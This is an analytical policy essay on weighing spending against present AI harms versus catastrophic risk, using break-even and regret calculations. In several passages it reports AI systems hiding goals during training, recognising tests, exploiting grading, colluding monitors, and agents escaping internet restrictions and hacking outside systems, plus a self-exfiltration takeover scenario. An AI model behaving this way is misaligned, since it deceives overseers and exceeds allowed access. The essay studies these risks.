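Governments and companies already know many ways to stop human attackers. Barak recommends stronger cybersecurity, checks on DNA orders, early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment. Several of these would help in a natural pandemic too.

They could also block some routes to an AI takeover. Barak recounts a scenario from a book by Yudkowsky and Soares in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. Better network security would make the escape harder, and faster vaccines would leave people less desperate. Richards and colleagues similarly argue that the best protection against manipulation by a future AI system is to work on the scams people run with AI today.

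A defence with more than one use is easier to justify. Suppose a $100 million virus detection network would save $10 billion if an engineered pandemic began. With no other benefit, it would be worth the money only if the chance of such a pandemic during its lifetime was above 1%. If it also saves $70 million by catching ordinary outbreaks early, the chance only has to be above 0.3%.

Barak expects AI to help defenders of computer networks more than attackers in the long run. Cheap programming would let companies fix flaws without giving up new features, and a hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents watch its network day and night. But attackers may adopt the technology sooner. In the British government's tests, OpenAI's models broke into a company network that no security team was watching, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly small organisations get these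 defences. Barak is less sure who has the advantage in biology. Barak thinks refusing dangerous questions only gives people time to build other defences, because models that anyone can download keep improving.

The objection is that some dangers need defences of their own. Barak thinks developers can use one current model to monitor another because models that go wrong usually misread a task or pursue it in a bad way, and don't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. If future models did share a hidden goal, the monitor might cooperate with the model it was watching, and adding more monitors would not help. Defences against fraudsters would not solve this problem. Research on making AI systems safe and controllable comes first in Barak's list of measures that would do good in most scenarios.

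Some defences against one danger make another worse. Richards and colleagues point out that a ban on publishing AI models might help prevent a runaway system but could make it harder to inspect AI or break up monopolies. A supporter of the tractability claim can still fund the shared defences first, but that leaves the problem of hidden goals unfunded unless the official sets money aside for it.

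### Reasons the public can check

Supporters of the legitimacy claim share Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing restrictions on guessed probabilities. Barak wants restrictions to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks" and opposes broad ones motivated by hypothetical risks. This preference comes mainly from a worry about power, because reserving the best AI for governments and a few trusted companies might stop some attacks but would leave everyone else dependent on them.

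A rule that DNA suppliers must screen their orders is narrow, and an auditor can test it. Allowing only licensed companies to train large models affects many more people, and the case for it depends on a forecast they can't check.

Barak still thinks the coming decade could go very badly through catastrophic misuse or through catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems disempower people or harm them on a mass scale. Barak considers a gradual takeover by successive AI systems less likely than before but does not rule it out. Barak expects misalignment either to shrink or to grow as AI does more of the research that produces its successors, and is optimistic but not certain that it will shrink. Barak also keeps open the option of pausing AI development, provided that governments can verify the pause.

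The effect of Barak's principle depends on what counts as a measurable risk. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, but a laboratory can measure how well a model answers questions about making a virus. If that test counts as measuring the risk, the principle would allow strict rules against a disaster that has never happened. If the principle requires a record of harm, it would delay any rule until after the first disaster.

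Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

But a restriction on AI resembles both cases, since it may prevent a disaster and also limits the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong. Price's low bar is for taking a risk seriously, which an official can do by paying for research and tests. The official can then ask for stronger evidence before prohibiting anything.

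In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that calculations which count distant generations look neutral but favour one moral theory over others, because the totals outweigh even violations of the rights of people alive now. Better measurement would not answer this objection. Counting only present lives answers part of it, but someone who puts rights first would still reject adding up harms in this way.

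### The distraction argument

Many critics also claim that talk of extinction harms present victims by drawing attention away from them. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument with two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has had the four effects in the table. The second is that, if so, the discussion distracts from the harm AI does today.

| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | Reason for doubt |
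|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, also dominated policy debates, and usually played risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Google publicly apologised for biased images from its AI, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from warning regulators |
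| Politicians write laws about future AI instead of present AI | In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They reject the second premise because attention to one danger of AI may increase attention to others. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. They conclude that the evidence gives the argument little support.

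Some of that evidence is out of date because California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, a year after the veto. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2023 for a pause in AI development. A more serious problem is that the reconstruction leaves out the best version of the argument, by Richards and colleagues, which doesn't depend on any of the four effects. They observe that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Making extinction a top priority therefore takes something from other causes, even if every company and politician is sincere. Growing interest in present harms doesn't refute this version, because interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

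Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a stronger accusation. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies delay regulation by pointing to future harms, much as tobacco companies delayed it by asking for more research into known ones. As evidence, Kayser-Bril cites some executives who called for a pause in 2023 and then did not pause, and the president of the European Commission, who spoke of extinction that year and later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. These events fit the accusation but don't prove the motive. Not every company followed the supposed strategy, either. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among those who wanted less talk of speculative dangers.

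### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all from the United States except 1,500 from Britain. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times.

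Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was to happen within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
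| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The headlines made people see AI as more capable of existential harm. In the first experiment, they also made people see it as more capable of immediate harm. Participants in the June experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

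One result does suggest distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the adjusted p-value of 0.051 just missed the usual 0.05 limit for significance. The larger June experiment did not replicate this result. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall in June was probably small.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that people become more concerned about AI when messages describe harms close to their lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They also write that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

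These surveys can't show how talk of extinction affects budgets or laws. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but an official who spends $1 million on one can't spend it on the other. The participants were also members of the public who read a few headlines, not ministers or foundation directors who had heard the same warnings for years. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open the effect on funding and regulators' attention.

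### Where the money and the laws have gone

Donors concerned with catastrophic risk have quickly increased their spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the largest, Coefficient Giving, spent $409 million on AI safety in 2025 and will spend about $1 billion in 2026. Its figures for all the funders it lists total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in 2026, though many are rough guesses and some money may appear twice.

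On the other side, ten US foundations have pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year on average. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, work and security as the areas they will fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first grants, which came in May 2026.

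The large gap isn't evidence that funding for one cause reduced funding for the other. The safety donors might otherwise have given to global health or animal welfare rather than to work on fraud or discrimination. "AI safety" also includes work against misuse. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, covers defences against biological and cyber attacks. Neither total includes what police forces and banks spend on fighting fraud.

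US states have mostly passed AI laws about present harms. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 136 passed in 2025, of which 65, or 48%, dealt with deepfakes. The main exception was SB 53, California's safety law for the most advanced models. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts another 109 by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots. At that point, Illinois was the only state close to joining California and New York in having a safety law for the most advanced models. These counts give a minor disclosure rule the same weight as SB 53, but they show little sign that catastrophic risks have distracted legislators from present harms.

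Brennen reports a "near total collapse" of broad protection against one present harm, discrimination by algorithms, after Colorado cut back its 2024 law. Brennen suggests that federal pressure helped change what states chose to regulate. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws but indicated that rules on child safety should survive. This points to a conflict over regulation itself, in which fears of extinction played no obvious role.

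### Critics who want different policies

People who want less attention to extinction disagree about what should replace it. Some want to focus on crime and terrorism, with more investigators, better fraud controls and checks on who can buy dangerous materials. Others want to focus on discrimination, surveillance and the power of large companies. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, want developers and governments to assess how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights.

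Britain has already had to choose between these agendas. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and continued work on chemical and biological weapons. The document also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

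This was close to what critics worried about crime would ask for, but it alarmed critics worried about rights. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the new institute's partnership with a defence laboratory and warned that using commercial AI models for national security creates its own dangers. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister told a parliamentary committee that others in government were dealing with bias and free speech. The institute's chair said it had concentrated on security from the start, so the change may have been smaller than it looked. Still, crime and national security, rather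 than extinction, displaced bias from the institute's stated remit.

The two agendas can also conflict directly. Companies that keep and search records of what people ask AI models are more likely to catch someone planning an attack, but the same records could help a government watch its opponents. Barak proposes a compromise in which AI monitors read the records under strict rules about what they may report, and no human has access.

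Lazar and colleagues belong mainly with the critics of power. They warn of malicious users, but they also write that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gain wealth and control, and that the leaders of AI companies are best placed to do so. An official who cites their "rogue human" only to justify a larger police budget would leave out the people they worry about most.

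## The argument that rare catastrophes are neglected

People who lose money to fraud can complain, vote and sue, but a disaster that has never happened has no victims to do so, and nobody can identify the people whom a precaution saved. Supporters of more spending on catastrophic risk argue that governments and companies therefore budget too little for the rarest and largest harms, even when they know about them.

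### Few rewards for preventing a disaster

Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, argued in the book *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments neglect unlikely disasters. Weeks after it came out, a tsunami killed more than 220,000 people around the Indian Ocean, which had no warning system. Posner explained that if such a tsunami comes once a century on average, an official who serves four years has a 96% chance of leaving office before one arrives. The official would have to pay for a warning system now, and any credit would probably go to a successor. Posner added that busy officials ignore risks that seem remote, and that small countries wait for large ones to pay. The Pacific had a warning system, but the US set it up only after a tsunami killed people in Hawaii in 1946.

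Voters contribute to the neglect of rare catastrophes. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before one, although the study estimated that $1 of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Insurance does not correct this neglect, because insurers cannot spread the losses from a disaster that hits all their customers at once. Ordinary home insurance excludes war and nuclear accidents, so nobody gets a lower premium for making either less likely.

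American preparation for pandemics followed this pattern. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the national stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 respirators, the masks that protect medical staff, and the government never replaced most of them. Federal grants for local health emergencies fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million in 2019. When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile held roughly 12 million of the 3.5 billion respirators that health officials thought a severe pandemic could require.

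Asteroid defence is the best counterexample, because governments have funded it even though no asteroid has killed large numbers of people in recorded history. NASA has found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

But asteroids are an unusually easy case. In 1994 astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, which showed what an impact could do. The search is cheap, and no industry loses money from it. Limits on AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, so Posner's explanation fits AI better than asteroids. His explanation gives a reason to expect too little spending, but working out the size of the shortfall requires cost-benefit estimates.

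### When the first mistake is final

Engineers often make a technology safe by studying its failures. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and designers built later aircraft to withstand it.

This kind of correction lowers the value of acting early. Suppose a flaw in a payment system would cost $1 billion a year for 50 years if left alone, but a bank would notice the losses and fix it within a year. Fixing the flaw in advance saves only $1 billion, because the bank would have prevented the other $49 billion anyway. Nobody could make such a correction after an extinction, so preventing one saves everything that would have been lost. This is a reason to prioritize irreversible harms over recoverable harms of the same initial size.

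One objection is that very few disasters are final. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would leave billions of survivors to learn from it, and so would almost any event above California's legal threshold of 50 deaths. Smaller failures might come before even a final disaster and give people a chance to correct the problem.

Smaller failures help only if somebody notices them. Shulman and Thornley mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents but lacked the expertise. It sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo building in 1993, but the authorities did not recognise the attempt until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the city's underground two years later.

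With AI, the failures might also stop appearing while the danger remains. Shulman and Thornley describe how a system with the wrong goals would have reason to perform well in training and hide those goals until it could no longer be stopped. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports a related warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to prioritise preventing extinction or a permanent loss of control, but a weak reason to prioritise preventing most other catastrophes.

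### Evidence that may come too late

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly, so governments may either lock in rules that don't work or leave people unprotected.

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the disaster. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect 15 months later. At that rate of doubling, the tasks would have become 13 to 32 times longer in those 15 months.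 A legislature that starts work when the evidence arrives will be regulating much more capable systems by the time it finishes.

Critics reply that an argument for acting without evidence would justify emergency measures against any disaster people can imagine, such as an attack by hostile aliens. They also object that someone who treats a lack of evidence as a sign that the evidence will come too late can never be proved wrong.

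Defenders can set a limit by requiring partial evidence, such as a plausible route to the disaster and tests showing that AI can already complete some of its steps. A government could also write a law in advance that takes effect only if a model passes a stated test, which would speed up the response without imposing the burden now. These conditions rule out the aliens, but they also concede much of the criticism, since they require some evidence before any action, and the weaker the evidence, the less burdensome and more reversible the action should be.

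### Disasters that leave no record

Survivors also see a biased sample of dangers. A clerk who interviews only the captains who return to port will underestimate how common severe storms are, because many of the ships that met one sank. Likewise, no human civilisation could have a record of its own extinction.

Thomas replied to this "anthropic shadow" argument that long survival is evidence that the danger is low. That reply is weaker for recent dangers. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates of the chance of a nuclear war between the US and Russia that range from 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The chance of going seventy-five years without such a war would be 98.5% at the lowest rate and 69% at the highest, so survival is unsurprising either way. The anthropic shadow argument is the weakest part of the case for more spending. It is a good reason not to feel reassured by a quiet past, but it is not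 evidence that any particular risk is high.

### How much money each problem gets

The simplest claim is that catastrophic risks receive very little money. Manifund estimates donors' spending on AI safety at about $570 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in 2026. The research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that the world would spend $213 billion on information security that year and $240 billion the next. Juniper Research put spending on fraud detection and prevention at about $21 billion in 2025. By these estimates, spending on information security was about 370 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025, and about 126 times in 2026.

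Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the international convention banning biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Low spending matters because the first projects in a field are often the best. If every doubling of spending reduced each problem by the same amount, the effect of the next dollar would be inversely proportional to the money already being spent. A dollar for AI safety would then have achieved 370 times as much as a dollar for information security in 2025 and 126 times as much in 2026. On this reasoning, the growth in donations removed two-thirds of the advantage in one year.

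The comparison also leaves out what AI companies themselves spend on safety. Gan assumes in a model that a leading laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. For a company that spent $20 billion a year on computing, that would be $1 billion, about as much as the largest donor expected to spend in 2026. But companies' commitments to safety research may not last. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

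Some information security spending also guards against catastrophe, for example by making AI models harder to steal, so the true gap is smaller than 126-fold, though probably still large. Whether the gap is a mistake depends on how much good extra money could do, since a field may be small because nobody knows what to spend more money on.

### Whether loss of control is still neglected

Attention to catastrophic risks has grown faster than funding. Druzin and colleagues complained in 2025 that regulation did not address the risk of extinction from AI. That is now partly out of date, because the California and New York laws and the EU's Code of Practice all cover loss of control. In August 2026 US lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

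The public is also concerned. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for such limits, and respondents did not have to pay for them, so the survey is better evidence that people are aware of the risk than that they would pay to reduce it.

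Several incidents in summer 2026 contributed to this attention. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems. B360 Nepal reports that more than 1,000 technology workers then signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

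The companies themselves paused some training. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it announced monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

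OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models. During a training run, an agent had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes stricter arrangements that followed. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

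A sceptic can read the September pause as ordinary trial and error, in which OpenAI found a fault, stopped and fixed it. The company could still correct the system, so the event fell short of loss of control. At least one of the summer's incidents also had a mundane cause, a testing company's configuration error that gave a Meta model the internet access it used to hack an outside system. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, interviewed about the incidents in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), thinks that those who predict disaster are mistaken.

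The less comforting reading is that OpenAI's restrictions failed about a month after it announced tighter ones. Together, the incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get around limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence about whether a future system would resist correction after people noticed the problem.

### Christiano's warning and the sceptics

In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions on Earth, and people who want to stop them cannot. Many people would probably die, but the definition does not require it. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano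 thinks the chance of a takeover within three years is roughly even.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the reasoning behind this, which is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

Days later, Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A constant 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years, while the coin-flip estimate for three years implies about 21% a year. The two estimates are compatible because the coin-flip estimate assumes development at full speed.

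Christiano spoke as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study put the risk of extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 at 0.12%. Part of the difference between his estimate and theirs comes from definitions, since a takeover could leave most people alive. The rest is a difference in judgement that past records cannot settle, and one expert's warning is weaker evidence than a panel's.

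Some readers discount all such warnings because the industry may benefit from them. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that company leaders who support a slowdown may have selfish reasons, but add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A selfish motive is a reason to check the leaders' warnings against other evidence, but it cannot show that the warnings are false.

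More careful sceptics accept that AI is improving fast. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of AI as a separate species. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) keeps this view but adds the condition that no discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

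Williams cites some evidence that bears on Narayanan's condition. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI itself. This is the kind of change the condition describes, though it is not yet an explosion.

Williams is also a sceptic and starts from the principle that extraordinary events are rare. But he concedes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, and that the best of them cast doubt only on the speed and size of the changes. He concludes that the possibility of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions. That seems right, so an official can think the risk deserves money without accepting Christiano's 10%.

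### When acting could do harm

The hardest objection to more spending is that nobody knows how a loss of control would happen, so a measure against it might be useless or make it more likely. For example, OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly to make advanced AI safe, but its release of ChatGPT in 2022 intensified the competition that many safety researchers now want to slow.

Even slowing research down can increase the danger. Gan separates the danger of each advance in capability from the danger that builds up every month a model is in use. Slower research doesn't change the first kind, but it increases the second because people use each dangerous model for longer.

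Suppose a model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month and remains in use for 10 months before a safer one replaces it. The total risk is about 10%. If slower research extends that to 15 months, the total risk rises to about 14%. The delay lowers the total risk only if the extra time for safety work cuts the monthly chance by more than a third.

According to Constantin, Christiano thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have such weak security that unsophisticated intruders recently got into their systems. In his view, if these companies slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take six to 12 months, but he admits that few others share this view.

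An official can include the chance that a measure will do harm when estimating its benefit. If a measure has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 points, a fifth of what its supporters promise. At even odds, the expected benefit is zero, no matter how large the catastrophe is or how little others spend on preventing it.

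This objection is strongest against large measures that depend on one theory of the danger. It is weaker against better security at AI laboratories, because stolen models are dangerous under many theories and testers can check whether the defences work. Research into how AI systems form and hide goals could reveal the mechanism, though Gan notes that safety research sometimes also makes models more capable. Before paying for any of this work, an official should ask which route to disaster it would block and what result would show that it had made matters worse.

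## Dividing one budget between the two

Preventing fraud and preventing catastrophe can both deserve money, so the official still has to decide how much to spend on each. As in the earlier example of policing and disease surveillance, that depends on what the next dollar would achieve in each use, and the larger problem is not always the better place to spend it.

### What the next dollar achieves

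The risk management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Suppose that AI-assisted crime will cost $20 billion over the next few years, and that a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the value of a million lives at $10 million each, has a 1% chance of happening in the same period. The expected losses are $20 billion from crime and $100 billion from the catastrophe, so the catastrophe would get five-sixths of the budget.

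Suppose the official has $1 billion to spend on one of two programmes. Programme A would prevent $3 billion of measured crime. Programme B would cut the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, which would prevent an expected $1 billion of loss. The official should fund A because, although the catastrophe is the larger problem, each dollar spent on A prevents three times as much loss.

Dividing the budget in proportion to harm is best in the special case where each doubling of spending removes the same share of either problem. Nobody has shown that spending reduces crime and catastrophic risk in such similar ways.

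### The break-even probability

If the chance of the catastrophe is *p*, B is worth *p* × 1% × $10 trillion, or *p* × $100 billion. That equals A's $3 billion when *p* is 3%, the break-even probability. Above 3%, B does more expected good than A. An official who cannot estimate *p* may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 3%.

The answer depends just as much on how well B works.

| B cuts the chance of catastrophe by | Value of B | Break-even probability |
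|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of its value | *p* × $10 billion | 30% |
| 1% of its value | *p* × $100 billion | 3% |
| 10% of its value | *p* × $1 trillion | 0.3% |

If *p* were 21%, the Delphi panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks, B would still be worth less than A in the top row, but 70 times as much as A in the bottom row. A tenfold disagreement about effectiveness changes the decision as much as a tenfold disagreement about *p*, though people who argue about catastrophic risk mostly argue about *p*. The budget that Jones calculated for AI risk was similarly sensitive to effectiveness.

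A's value is also an estimate. If A could prevent between $1 billion and $5 billion of crime, the break-even probability for the middle row is between 1% and 5%.

### Counterterrorism spending after 2001

Break-even analysis has a documented use in a similar dispute. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, examined the $75 billion a year that US governments had added to domestic security spending since the attacks of 11 September 2001. They calculated the benefit of security spending as:

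benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

They assumed that older measures and a more alert public had already removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk. For attacks that each cost $100 million, the spending would break even only if there would otherwise be 1,667 successful attacks a year, more than four a day. For a $5 trillion nuclear explosion in a city, it would break even at one attack every 30 years.

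Mueller and Stewart conclude that the spending was excessive. They are convincing about ordinary attacks, since Islamist extremists outside war zones killed only 200 to 300 people a year worldwide in the years after 2001. That record is much weaker evidence about nuclear attacks. They also calculate break-even figures for one size of attack at a time, although the same spending might prevent several sizes. Suppose that without the spending there would be ten $100 million attacks a year, a 10% chance of a $200 billion attack, and a 1% chance of the nuclear explosion. The benefits would be $0.45 billion, $9 billion and $22.5 billion respectively. The total of about $32 billion is less than half the cost, but 70% of that benefit comes from the nuclear explosion, the event with the least evidence.

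The same article describes how the Department of Homeland Security sometimes avoided the question. The department scored a target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target that nobody was expected to attack could score 80 and 0 and outrank one that scored 50 and 20, whereas multiplying the scores would have ranked the first target last.

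### When the break-even point misleads

In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends that regulators who cannot quantify a rule's benefits use break-even analysis, which means asking how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. He thinks the method helps most when a regulator can at least set an upper or lower limit on the benefits.

In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) doubts that regulators who cannot estimate a probability will do much better at putting bounds on it. US agencies failed to foresee that terrorists would use airliners as weapons or that a deep-water oil rig might have a massive blowout. An agency that approves similar projects for years without an accident can also come to treat a small risk as no risk.

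Farber adds that a regulator should not ask only whether *p* is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. There is then an 80% chance that A is the better choice. But the average value of *p* is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4.1%, so B is worth about $4.1 billion on average, compared with $3 billion for A.

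### If *p* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%

An official who cannot say how likely the different values of *p* are cannot average over them. The table compares the programmes at the lowest and highest values of *p*, in billions of dollars. Total expected loss includes the $20 billion of crime and the catastrophe. Regret is the difference in expected loss between a choice and the best choice for that value of *p*.

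| | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of A | 3 | 3 |
| Benefit of B | 0.1 | 20 |
| Regret from choosing A | 0 | 17 |
| Regret from choosing B | 2.9 | 0 |
| Total expected loss with A | 27 | 2,017 |
| Total expected loss with B | 29.9 | 2,000 |

The largest possible regret is $17 billion for A and $2.9 billion for B, so the regret rule favours B. It would favour A if the top of the range were below 5.9%.

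The official may be able to split the money. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a formula for dividing patients between two treatments when nobody knows which is better. Applied to this budget, it gives:

share for B = (20 − 3) / [(20 − 3) + (3 − 0.1)] = 85%

At this split, regret is the same at both ends of the range. The formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) puts the largest regret at 17 × 2.9 / (17 + 2.9), or about $2.5 billion, compared with $2.9 billion if all the money goes to B. Manski favors splitting because it limits the damage from either mistake. Here the improvement is modest, and the 85% is only as reliable as the range used to calculate it. If B were a tenth as effective, A would be better at every value of *p* and should get all the money. If B were ten times as effective,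 its share would rise to 99%.

### Why the worst-case rule gives two answers

The worst-case rule favours A if the official compares benefits, because A's benefit is at least $3 billion, while B's can be as low as $0.1 billion. But the same rule favours B if the official compares total expected losses, which can reach $2,017 billion with A and $2,000 billion with B.

The answer changes because the two versions have different worst cases. When the official counts benefits, B does worst if the danger was small all along, because the money then achieved almost nothing. When the official counts total losses, the worst case is a *p* of 20%, because losses are smaller when the danger is small. B helps most at that *p*.

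Regret is the same either way. For any value of *p*, the losses that neither programme prevents are the same whichever one the official chooses, so they cancel out when the official subtracts one result from the other. They also cancel out when the official compares expected values.

Total losses are the better basis for the worst-case rule, because people have to live with whatever harm remains. Manski likewise defines the rule by how well society fares in each state of the world. But one alarming estimate can still settle the choice under this version, which favours B whenever the top of the range is above 3%. An official who uses the rule should state which version they are using, since someone who wanted a particular answer could choose the version that gives it.

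### Diminishing returns

The calculations so far assume that half the money buys half the benefit, but the first dollars usually achieve more than later ones. Mueller and Stewart observe that people tend to start with cheap, effective measures, such as putting up a warning sign at a dangerous bend before rebuilding the road.

Suppose each programme's benefit grows with the square root of the money it receives, so that a quarter of the money buys half the benefit. The official should then move money from one programme to the other until the next dollar does equal good in both. If A gets *a* and B gets *b*, this happens when:

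3/√*a* = 100*p*/√*b*

| Chance of catastrophe | Best share for B | Benefit with everything in the better programme | Benefit with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 1% | 10% | $3.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 3% | 50% | $3.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
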